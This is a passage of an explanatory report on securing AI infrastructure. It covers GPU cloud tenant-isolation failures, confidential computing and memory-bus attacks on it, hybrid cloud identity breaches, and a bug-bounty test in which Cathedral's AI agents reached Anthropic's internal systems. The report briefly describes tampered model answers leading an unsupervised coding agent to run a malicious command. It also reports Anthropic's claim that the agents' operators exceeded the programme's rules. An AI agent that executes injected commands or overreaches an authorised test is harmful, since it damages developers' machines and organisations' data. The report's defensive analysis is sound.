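Together, these faults gave an attacker three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in its workload. The auditors built a demonstration of one in an afternoon. At their request, the provider created a second account for them, and they ran code in it from their first account. This proved that the boundary between tenants had failed, and no real customer was attacked.

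One of the other tenants was a well-known company that sells access to open models, including through the marketplace OpenRouter. The auditors say the weaknesses they found let them read other tenants' data, including on public inference services. They also warn that an intruder could change a model's answers, which might cause a coding agent set to act without approval to run a malicious command on a developer's computer. They do not report testing this attack on real users.

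The repair took a few months of follow-up. The provider mainly upgraded vCluster and followed its maker's recommendations, according to Nanos and colleagues. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) confirms that the provider ran tenants on shared servers against the company's advice. The company says it helped the provider adopt a safer design before the audit appeared. It has a commercial interest in blaming the configuration, but its account matches the auditors'.

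vCluster adds that CoreWeave's older service, CoreWeave Classic, also combined separate control planes with shared servers. CoreWeave later built its own Kubernetes service, which took years and a large team. This suggests that the design appeals even to capable operators, probably because it makes it quick to add customers.

At several providers, the auditors' NVIDIAScape escapes were contained by a virtual machine. The auditors did not try to break out of it, so the tests show why a second boundary helps but not how strong it is. Their audit summary also mentions breakouts from virtual machines, but their detailed findings do not describe one.

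Both large and small companies ran outdated software. Microsoft's Azure ran an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum in both tested environments, although its Kubernetes service passed the other version checks that applied. One unnamed provider failed all four of its checks. Only a handful of the tested GPU clouds monitored new security notices automatically, and most of the others updated monthly or less often. Nanos and colleagues advise operators to join NVIDIA's programme for early warning of flaws, so that they have patches ready when the details become public.

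### Weighing the audit

The audit's published results do not establish the claim in its title, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. Nanos and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. They also do not name the providers in the most serious cases, so customers cannot tell whether they were exposed.

The sample included only providers that had supplied clusters for testing, so it was not random. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), the full ratings that followed in September, counts 323 providers in the market. A provider that knows it will be audited might prepare more carefully than usual, but it might also hand over an unfinished cluster, as one did.

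At least one fabric finding appears to predate the audit. Nanos and colleagues say a provider's marketing team asked them twice in April 2026 to remove or soften a published sentence about visible endpoints. The provider said its engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. The auditors kept the finding but corrected the test date to November 2025. The disputed finding was probably the one involving 532 hostnames, though the auditors do not say so directly.

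SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, since it sells research and consulting and its ratings can influence customers. When providers were slow to respond or hostile, the auditors told those providers' current and prospective customers and investors about the faults. This may have sped up repairs, but it also means the firm was not a neutral observer. The auditors say that every provider either confirmed a repair in writing or let them verify one.

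The findings are more worrying in one respect because the faults are old, so an attacker would not have needed to discover anything new. Their age also makes the faults easier to fix. The audit provides little evidence of how well a carefully maintained GPU cloud would withstand a skilled attacker with an unknown flaw.

Other evidence supports this conclusion but is thin. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading GPU clouds and trusted only one with customer workloads. Wendell wrote that some "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". This is a customer's judgement, without published test results. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in September that GPU clouds have "limited cybersecurity", but SemiAnalysis presents the remark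 as a response to its own article, so it is not independent confirmation.

The later *ClusterMAX 3.0* reviewed 77 providers and gave medals to only 19. Its ratings combine security with reliability, performance, support and price, so a provider without a medal is not necessarily insecure.

### What large AI developers demand instead

According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI developers avoid many of these problems by renting whole bare-metal clusters. They insist on zero-trust policies, under which systems check every request, including those from inside the network, and they generally give the operator only read access to their systems. The auditors do not name the developers or quote any contracts, so it is unclear how common or strict these terms are.

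Some providers, including Lambda, sell a similar arrangement. *Superclusters Security Overview* (Lambda, 2025) describes clusters that share no components with other tenants from the perimeter firewall inwards. Customers get administrator control from the first day and can revoke Lambda's access at any time. Lambda also reports completing a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. This is different from testing whether someone can break into the cluster.

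A dedicated cluster removes most opportunities for one tenant to attack another, but few small customers need enough GPUs to justify one. Restricting the operator's access can also slow repairs. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and a technician without access may have to wait for the customer.

Smaller tenants have to rely more on questions and simple checks. They can ask whether they are limited members of the default partition, who holds their storage keys and whether the monitoring database itself separates customers. vCluster recommends that operators try to reach machines outside a tenant's network, and tenants can ask to see the results. They can also ask how the provider handles reports of security flaws. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one GPU cloud, Together, that paid outside researchers for such reports.

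Even a developer with its own cluster depends on the company that owns the machines. Revoking the operator's login does not stop its staff from reaching the hardware, and the operator may still control the BMCs.

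## Confidential computing: keeping data and weights from the operator

Confidential computing is meant to let a tenant use an operator's servers without letting the operator read the data or the weights. The workload runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the processor isolates from the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the operator's administrators.

Encrypting disks and networks does not keep data and weights from the operator, because ordinary processors compute on decrypted values. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that the computation needs full access to the inputs, weights and outputs. An operator that controls the hypervisor can copy all three from memory while the model runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) still computes on decrypted values, but it confines them to places the operator's software should be unable to reach.

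### A protected session, step by step

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never receives. NVIDIA's data center GPUs have had a matching confidential mode since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, with details from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) and a NIST draft, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026).

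1. Prepare the model. The model owner builds and signs the software image that will run the model, and encrypts the weights. It stores the decryption key in a key service, with a policy listing the software, firmware and hardware it accepts.
2. Start the virtual machine. The operator launches the image on a CPU with TDX or SEV-SNP. The CPU records a fingerprint of the software as it loads, much as measured boot does for a physical server.
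3. Connect the GPU. The GPU starts in confidential mode, which closes its debugging port and keeps the BMC away from tenant data. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret session key.
4. Collect evidence. A verifier sends a random number. As in a measured boot, the virtual machine returns signed reports tied to this number, here from both the CPU and the GPU.
5. Check the evidence. The verifier traces the signatures back to the chip makers and compares the fingerprints, firmware versions and settings with the approved values.
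6. Release the key. If the evidence satisfies the policy, the key service sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can open. In the NIST draft, the virtual machine creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in its signed evidence, and the service uses that key to encrypt its reply.
7. Load the model. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, sends them to the GPU over an encrypted path and starts accepting requests.

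Bartock and colleagues demonstrated the key release on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an encrypted model and sample health data. Their design relies on Intel's verification service, and Knoll works for Intel. The demonstration covers only the CPU, so it does not test the steps that involve a GPU.

A GPU normally has no access to a confidential virtual machine's memory. The driver therefore encrypts data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it in its own protected memory. The operator can read the buffer but finds only encrypted data. Each message also uses a new counter value:

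encrypted message = encrypt(key, counter, data)

The counter makes identical messages look different. The receiver keeps its own count, so it rejects a message that somebody has recorded and resent. A tag on each message exposes any changes. The server's main memory encryption has no such counter, and the memory attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploit this.

### Two secrets and two key holders

In the example of the hospital that fine-tunes a vendor's model on rented servers, the vendor wants to keep its weights secret and the hospital its patient records. Each party encrypts its own secret and keeps the key in a service it controls. The two services release their keys only to a virtual machine that runs an image both parties have approved. The GPU cloud starts the virtual machine but receives neither key.

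The vendor has to reject any image that would let hospital staff log in and copy the weights, and the hospital has to reject any that could send records to the vendor, even inside an error report. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties can agree on signed software, permitted network connections, logging rules and conditions for key release without showing each other all their source code. The hospital may still want an independent audit of the code that handles patient records, because a matching fingerprint proves only that the approved code is running, and that code could still leak data.

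Since the fine-tuned weights derive from both secrets, the software could encrypt them twice, once with each party's key, so that neither party could decrypt them alone. The parties would still have to agree in the contract who keeps the weights when the licence ends.

### Which links are encrypted

Large models run on several GPUs, so encrypting the path between CPU and GPU is not enough. Coverage has grown with each generation of NVIDIA hardware:

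| Generation | CPU to GPU | NVLink between GPUs | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted | Unencrypted | 8 GPUs in one server |
| Blackwell | Encrypted | Encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 GPUs in one rack |

On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine can use either one GPU or all eight in the server. Using all eight keeps other tenants off the NVLink connections, but anyone who can tap those connections inside the server could read the data crossing them.

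The Vera Rubin entries are based on NVIDIA's announcements. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes the company as calling the rack the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment". The company's description covers the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, but not the InfiniBand-type links between racks.

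Links between servers are a serious limitation for training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential mode blocks direct RDMA transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. The paper does not measure the resulting delay, but training across many servers depends on fast direct transfers. For now, confidential computing is best suited to inference and to training jobs that fit within one protected group of GPUs.

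A newer standard, TDISP, lets a confidential virtual machine connect securely to a GPU or network card without bounce buffers. It could restore the direct path, but only if both the GPU and the network card support it. The server Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet have that support.

### What the protection costs

Published overheads range from almost nothing to more than a third, depending mainly on the software and on how much the GPUs communicate. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a rented H100 in Google's cloud. Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight Blackwell B200s.

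| Workload | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, inference | 1 H100 | 15 percent less output; 22 percent longer wait for the first word |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, inference | 1 H100 | 17 percent less output; 28 percent longer wait |
| Qwen3-8B, inference with standard software | 1 B200 | 34 to 39 percent less output |
| Qwen2.5-72B, inference with modified software | 1 B200 | Usually about 1 percent or less |
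| MiniMax-M2.7, inference with modified software | 4 B200s | About 1.5 percent less output |
| The same | 8 B200s | About 3 percent less output |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | Each step takes 13 percent longer |
| The same with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | Each step takes 24 percent longer |

Wang and colleagues report output losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent on the H100 because they divide the gap between normal and confidential output by the confidential output, which is lower. The table divides the gap by normal output, as Asad and Grunseid do. In the H100 tests, the larger model also reached its maximum load earlier, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15 to 25 percent more capacity on a similar machine.

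Almost none of the cost comes from the GPU's calculations. Every command the CPU sends to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test on a B200, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

185 commands × about 12.3 microseconds = 2.28 milliseconds

The step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, which reduced output by a third. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. In the Qwen3-8B test, the GPU also had to wait while the server copied each new piece of text back to the CPU. Asad and Grunseid fixed this by copying the text in the background, but popular programs for running models did not yet include the change.

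Encrypting NVLink traffic reduces bandwidth by roughly 10 to 18 percent, and software cannot remove this overhead. It slows work most when GPUs communicate heavily, as they do in training and while a model processes a prompt. Performance therefore falls proportionally more when answers are short. On eight B200s, the performance loss was 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens (word fragments), and about 1 percent for answers of 2,048. A discharge letter of around 400 words would be near the 512-token test, where the loss was 10 percent.

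Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the technology has low overhead. Their comparisons are careful and use the same server and disks in both modes, but the lowest overhead figures require modified software and suitable workloads. A tenant whose provider runs standard software should expect overhead closer to the H100 results, or worse.

### Attacks on the memory bus

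In 2025, researchers showed that cheap equipment could defeat the CPU's part of the protection. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot, where it could monitor or alter the traffic between the processor and its memory.

The traffic is encrypted, but the processor's method depends only on the key, the memory address and the data:

encrypted memory = encrypt(key, address, data)

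If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. An attacker who watches a program use a secret key can work out the key from these repetitions. Battering RAM instead made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so that an attacker could reach protected data through the second one.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
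|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Protected data from Intel's SGX; a way around AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel machines; other secret keys from AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of virtual machines. TEE.fail is the most relevant attack for AI because it works against TDX and on DDR5, the memory in current servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack extracted attestation keys even from some fully updated machines that still had trusted status.

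Those keys also undermine GPU attestation. The key service relies on the CPU's signature to verify that the software requesting the weights is running inside a protected virtual machine. An attacker with a stolen CPU key can sign the same statement for an ordinary virtual machine. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could use this to run AI workloads without any TEE protection. In the hospital's case, the vendor's service would release the key to the weights, and the attacker could copy them from unprotected memory without having to break the GPU itself.

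Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop, and SC Media reports that neither planned to release mitigations for TEE.fail. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", but their stated goals include stopping interposers on memory connections from leaking data. An attack using an interposer that costs less than $1,000 seems closer to the basic attacks they mean to prevent. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, however, lists physical attack as not covered.

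A complete fix would need new processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper proposing a partial remedy, notes that Intel's version of SGX for personal computers did vary its encryption with every write. Intel discontinued that version, partly because it was slow. The paper describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a more practical interposer. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The new board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. It drops selected writes, so the processor later reads old data that still decrypts correctly. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation. *DDRop* shows that TDX's protection against replayed memory fails against an interposer,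 although Asad and Grunseid describe TDX as able to detect replay.

### Why the exclusion matters most in colocation

A physical attack of this kind usually requires both access to the inside of the server and control of its software. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes and also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system kernel. *TEE Anchor* considers cloud providers' tightly guarded data centers more resistant because an attacker has to install a device on the machine. This is less reassuring in a colocation building, where visiting technicians and other tenants may get close to the racks.

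Who has both physical and administrative access depends on who owns the server. If a GPU cloud rents the cage, its staff have both, and they are the people the tenant wants protection from. If the hospital owns the server and runs the vendor's model on it, the hospital has both and could try to extract the weights. A building technician normally has only physical access, so they would also need a stolen login or a software flaw.

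The attacker may not need to enter the building. They could buy a server with a genuine Intel processor, extract its attestation key in a workshop and use that key to sign false evidence. A key service that accepts any genuine, updated processor would accept this evidence.

The key owner can reduce this risk by accepting only particular machines. Bartock and colleagues note that attestation reports include a unique platform identifier, so a tenant could add the identifiers of the servers in its cage to the release policy. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to establish which data center a confidential virtual machine runs in, and *TEE Anchor* would add an endorsement from the organisation that runs the machine. These measures should prevent a stranger from using a key from their own machine, but they fail if the endorsed organisation tampers with its servers, so the tenant must still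 trust the operator at least not to do that.

### Attacks that need no hardware

Other 2026 attacks use only software, so physical security does not stop them. AMD's SEV-SNP depends on a table that records which virtual machine owns each piece of memory. A security processor inside the chip sets up this table when the server starts. *Mior* (2026) showed that a malicious operator can redirect the security processor's reads and writes to a device the operator controls. The start-up checks pass, but the real table remains uninitialised. The hypervisor can then read and change the protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation.

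Chip makers can often fix software flaws with new firmware, and a key service can withhold keys from machines without the update. But this depends on the machine reporting its firmware version accurately. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors use to derive their attestation keys. Each firmware version has a different key, but someone with the secret can produce the key for any version. An attacked machine can therefore present valid proof of an update it never received. The safest policy for valuable weights would be to exclude Milan processors.

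A diversion attack can also defeat attestation. The client checks evidence from a genuine server, but the attacker redirects the encrypted connection to a compromised machine. This works because attestation identifies the software without establishing which server the client is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection and found that none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems. A working group of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, is adding mathematical checks of the protocol to its work.

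### Proprietary weights at customers' sites

Model vendors have usually kept their weights secret by running the model themselves and selling access over the internet, which requires customers to send them their data. With an open-weight model, customers can keep their data on their own servers, but anyone can copy the weights. NVIDIA promotes confidential computing as a third option, in which the vendor ships encrypted weights to the customer's servers and releases the key only after attestation.

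Companies have begun to adopt confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says Dell and SpaceXAI use it on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights and business data on customers' premises. Deepgram, which makes speech models, and the security company Fortanix offer a similar arrangement for regulated industries. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a tested set-up with a Dell server, AMD SEV-SNP and key release by Fortanix. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes work with Tinfoil to package weights in encrypted container images, so customers can distribute them with standard tools.

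In these arrangements, the vendor wants protection from its own customer, whereas in a public cloud the tenant wants protection from the company that owns the servers. Here the customer owns and administers the servers and can open them at any time, which makes the excluded physical attacks easiest. NVIDIA nevertheless says that the vendor "retains exclusive control" of the weights. A vendor should treat confidential computing as protection against ordinary administrators and stolen disks, and rely on contracts and the customer's reputation for protection against other threats.

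Private inference services instead use the same technology to keep users' prompts from the company that runs the model. Apple plans to use NVIDIA's confidential GPUs to expand its Private Cloud Compute service, according to NVIDIA. Meta's Private Processing is another example, and the diversion attack shows that even a large company's design can have gaps.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing vendor, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for controlling weights after they leave their owner. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a draft specification with software and a set of tests. The model owner signs a list of conditions, and a key broker checks that they are met before it releases the key. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said the standard "protects the model from the customer".

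In the usual exchange, the workload asks the broker for a single-use challenge and returns CPU evidence, plus GPU evidence if the owner requires it. The evidence links the challenge, the running software and a key specific to that launch. The main new feature is a common format for the owner's conditions, which could save vendors from writing a new arrangement for each customer.

The owner can also withdraw access later, which stops the broker from releasing the key again. However, a running virtual machine may already hold the key and the decrypted weights, and the owner can cut it off only if the approved software regularly checks that it still has permission to continue.

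OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in the Azure and Google clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Pogorelec concludes that passing the tests confirms the code's logic, but the hardware needs a separate test on the machine the owner plans to use.

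The standard also cannot protect against stolen attestation keys, because a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers users to the research on physical attacks.

### What remains exposed

Even if the hardware works perfectly, confidential computing leaves several risks:

- **Flawed code.** A bug in the inference software can leak data from inside the protected machine. Attestation may confirm that exactly this faulty version is running. The application can also write prompts to an ordinary log.
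- **Outputs.** The model's answers leave the protected environment by design. A rival can still use them for distillation, and an answer may repeat something the model memorised from patient records.
- **Traffic patterns.** The operator can see when requests arrive and how much encrypted data moves. It may be able to tell how busy a service is or estimate how long the answers are.
- **Denial of service.** The operator can still cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the virtual machine.
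- **Key administrators.** Somebody who can change the release policy can approve malicious software, so the vendor and the hospital should each require more than one person to approve changes.
- **The chip makers.** Intel, AMD and NVIDIA design the protections and issue the certificates that make attestation believable. A stolen signing key or a hidden flaw at one of them could affect every customer, and their unpublished designs are difficult for outsiders to check.

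Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip makers, because it lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The operator could run the model on the hospital's encrypted records and return an encrypted answer that only the hospital could decrypt. This is still far too slow for most language models. In tests on data center GPUs, BERT, a small language model from 2018, has taken from tens of seconds to several minutes to do a calculation that normally takes milliseconds. Most designs also protect only the user's data and leave the weights readable on the server, so the vendor in the hospital example would still have to trust the GPU cloud.

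## Links between private sites and public clouds

Confidential computing protects data inside one machine or rack. In a hybrid cloud, data also travels between a private site and a public cloud, and copies remain on both sides. The two sides often share logins, so an intruder on one side may be able to enter the other.

### Four hybrid patterns

A company with sensitive data but few GPUs can rent training capacity in a public cloud. For example, a hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters could keep its patient records on its own servers and upload only the letters needed for fine-tuning. The hospital can then download the finished weights, but the uploaded letters may remain in cloud storage, in caches on the GPU servers and in automatic backups.

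Private retrieval keeps documents on site but uses a hosted model. Guo and Tomlinson describe systems that fetch passages from company documents or live databases before the model answers. Each request reveals only a few passages, but if staff ask 2,000 questions a day and each one carries five passages of 2,000 characters, about 20 megabytes of hospital text leaves the site daily. Creating the embeddings can expose even more. If the hospital uses a hosted service for that step, it sends every document out once, even though the finished vector store stays on site.

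Some organisations send requests to the cloud only when their own servers are full. The model's weights have to be in the cloud in advance, because copying a terabyte over a 1-gigabit link takes more than two hours. The cloud therefore holds a permanent copy of the model, even in months when no requests are sent to it.

When several sites train one model together, each site can keep its raw data and exchange only gradients or updated weights. This appeals to hospitals that want a joint model but cannot pool their records. However, gradients can reveal something about the training data, and every site usually ends up with a complete set of weights, so a thief needs to break into only one site to steal the model.

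| Pattern | What goes to the cloud | What comes back | Copies that may remain in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data, rented training | Dataset, starting weights | Finished weights, checkpoints | Dataset, caches, checkpoints, backups, training logs |
| Private retrieval, hosted model | Questions and retrieved passages | Answers | Prompt logs and caches; embeddings or documents if a hosted service creates the embeddings |
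| Overflow at peak load | Weights in advance, then prompts | Answers, logs | Weights, search index, prompt logs |
| Training across sites | Gradients or updated weights | The same | Weights, checkpoints, training logs |

When a project ends, the tenant has to delete all these copies and may not know where they are. Iorga, Goren and colleagues (2026) warn in the NIST draft *Multi-Cloud Architecture Challenges* that providers may not tell customers exactly where their data is as it moves between services. A copy stored abroad may also come under another country's laws. Listing the copies as the data leaves is much easier than reconstructing the list afterwards.

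### One login for both sides

Federated identity lets people use one set of credentials at the private site and in the cloud. In one common arrangement, a server at the private site regularly copies accounts, and often scrambled versions of their passwords, into the cloud's directory. In another, the private site verifies the user and sends the cloud a signed statement called a token, which the cloud accepts instead of checking a password.

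Linking user accounts across a private site and a public cloud has security benefits. For example, disabling one account can shut a departing employee out of both. But anyone who controls the synchronisation server may be able to change a cloud password, and anyone who steals the key that signs the tokens can pose as any user. According to NSA's *Account for Complexities Introduced by Hybrid Cloud and Multi-Cloud Environments* (2024), attackers often target identity servers because the credentials there can give access to both environments. An organisation can use a specialist cloud service to manage identities instead, but that service may become a single point of failure for every account.

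### Storm-0501: from the private network into the cloud

In August 2025, Microsoft described how a criminal group it calls Storm-0501 used this connection against a large company with several subsidiaries. Each subsidiary had its own Active Directory, Microsoft's user directory for private networks. Synchronisation servers copied accounts from there to Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory. The attack went as follows:

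1. The attackers already had administrator rights on one private network. They checked which machines ran Microsoft's security software, apparently to avoid them.
2. They took over an unmonitored synchronisation server and used its account to map the cloud's users and permissions.
3. They tried to sign in as several privileged users. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone, and other sign-in rules stopped them.
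4. They moved to another subsidiary's network and took over its synchronisation server. This led them to an account that no person used, with the highest cloud rights and no second factor.
5. They reset that account's password on the private network, and the server copied the new password to the cloud. At the first login, the cloud asked for a second factor to be set up, so they registered their own.
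6. The sign-in rules also required an approved company device. The attackers moved between machines until they found one that qualified.
7. They added a back door that let them sign in as almost any user. Then they copied the company's stored data and deleted the originals and backups.

Locks and rules against deletion protected some of the data, but the attackers used their administrator rights to remove many of them. They encrypted the data they still could not delete, then deleted the key. Azure lets customers recover deleted keys for 90 days by default, so deleting the key could not permanently lock the company out. The attackers sent their ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from an account they had taken over.

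Microsoft does not mention any AI workloads, but the same rights would have let the attackers copy training data and checkpoints. Microsoft blames poor visibility partly on the limited use of Defender, a security product it sells, but the attackers' search for Defender supports that explanation.

Microsoft's most useful advice is to keep the most powerful cloud accounts entirely separate from the private directory, so that a password reset in that directory cannot affect them. It also recommends registering second factors for privileged users in advance. Microsoft has since restricted what synchronisation accounts can do.

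### CVE-2025-55241: a flaw on the provider's side

CVE-2025-55241 was a flaw in Entra ID itself, so better settings would not have stopped an attacker from exploiting it. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema describes discovering it in July 2025. When Microsoft's services communicated with each other, they used special tokens to act on behalf of users. An older interface to Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer's directory they came from.

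Mollema could therefore have used a token from a test directory to impersonate any user, including the top administrator, at almost any other Entra ID customer. The likely exceptions were customers of Microsoft's separate national clouds. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

The tokens worked for 24 hours, nobody could revoke them, and customers' sign-in rules did not apply to them. An intruder could read a company's directory without leaving a record in the company's logs. Changes to the directory usually left a record, but the changes looked like the work of a real administrator.

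Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after Mollema reported it and found no sign of abuse in its own data. Customers could not fully check this because they had no logs of who had read their directories. Microsoft told them they did not need to do anything. SecurityWeek objects that this notice hid how much damage a hostile state could have done with the flaw. Mollema tested the attack only on directories available for testing, so its global reach is a well-supported inference from how the system worked.

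A tenant can limit the damage from such a flaw by keeping some protections outside the shared directory. If the hospital's own key service releases a key only after attestation, a forged administrator login is not enough to decrypt the weights.

### Cathedral and Anthropic: entry through business software

Companies also connect outside software to their internal systems, which gives attackers another way in. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's systems through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic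 programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws.

Anthropic confirmed that the AI startup Cathedral had reached a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. The systems held some customers' and partners' business contact details and basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Washington Post's coverage. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, its source code or its model weights.

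Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the test shows. In its draft report, Cathedral describes the test as a wake-up call for every American company, as quoted in Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026). Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the risk to national security, did not fully follow the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

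They also give different impressions of how easy the attack was. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products. If so, the 12 hours cover only part of the effort. Anthropic also says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off the access the same day.

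Both companies have commercial reasons to present the events in their own favor. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at The Washington Post's request. He considered the problem significant and said Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, according to 凤凰网.

The researchers did not reach Anthropic's weights, but this is only weak evidence that the weights are well protected, because the researchers lost their access quickly and a hostile intruder might have gone further. Internal messages about models could also help an intruder choose the next target. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. The general remedy is to give each connected product access only to the data it needs and to let its credentials expire.

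### Who holds the keys

Cloud storage often encrypts files with two layers of keys:

stored file = encrypt(data key, file)

stored data key = encrypt(master key, data key)

The cloud stores the encrypted file and the encrypted data key. To read the file, a program needs whoever holds the master key to decrypt the data key. The location of the master key therefore determines how much an intruder with a stolen cloud administrator account can reach.

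| Where the master key is | Can the intruder read the data? | Can the cloud operator read it? | If the private site goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cloud, managed by the operator | Yes | Yes | Cloud jobs continue |
| In the cloud, managed by the tenant | Usually, if administrators can grant themselves access | Possibly | Cloud jobs continue |
| At the tenant's site, which decrypts data keys on request | Until the tenant refuses requests | While a job uses the data, unless confidential computing prevents it | New jobs cannot start |
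| At the tenant's site, which never releases any keys | No | No | No effect on storage, but the cloud can never process the data |

Destroying the master key when a project ends also makes forgotten backups unreadable, as long as nobody has kept the data key. It does not affect caches that hold decrypted data.

Managing keys and passwords is harder for organisations that use several providers. Iorga and colleagues note that each provider designs its storage for keys and passwords mainly for its own services. Customers may therefore keep copies in several places and have to replace every copy when a key changes.

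### Private circuits and link encryption

Large customers often connect to a public cloud through a private circuit, a leased connection that avoids the public internet. Many of these circuits pass through the meet-me room of a colocation building. A private circuit gives steadier speeds and keeps out attackers on the internet, but it does not necessarily encrypt traffic, so the carrier may be able to read it.

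Tenants can add encryption at several points. MACsec encrypts traffic on only one link at a time. IPsec, which many VPNs use, protects traffic between a gateway at the private site and one in the cloud, but leaves it readable inside both networks unless something else encrypts it. TLS, the encryption that websites use, protects data from one program to another. A tenant with sensitive data can use TLS inside an IPsec or MACsec connection, so that one faulty setting does not expose the data.

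Link encryption does not stop an intruder with a valid login, so an encrypted circuit would still have carried Storm-0501's traffic. NSA therefore also advises organisations to allow only the connections they need and to verify every identity before permitting a connection.

### The move to post-quantum encryption

An eavesdropper could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. This is a greater concern for patient records, which stay sensitive for decades, than for model weights, which may soon be obsolete. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist attacks by such computers.

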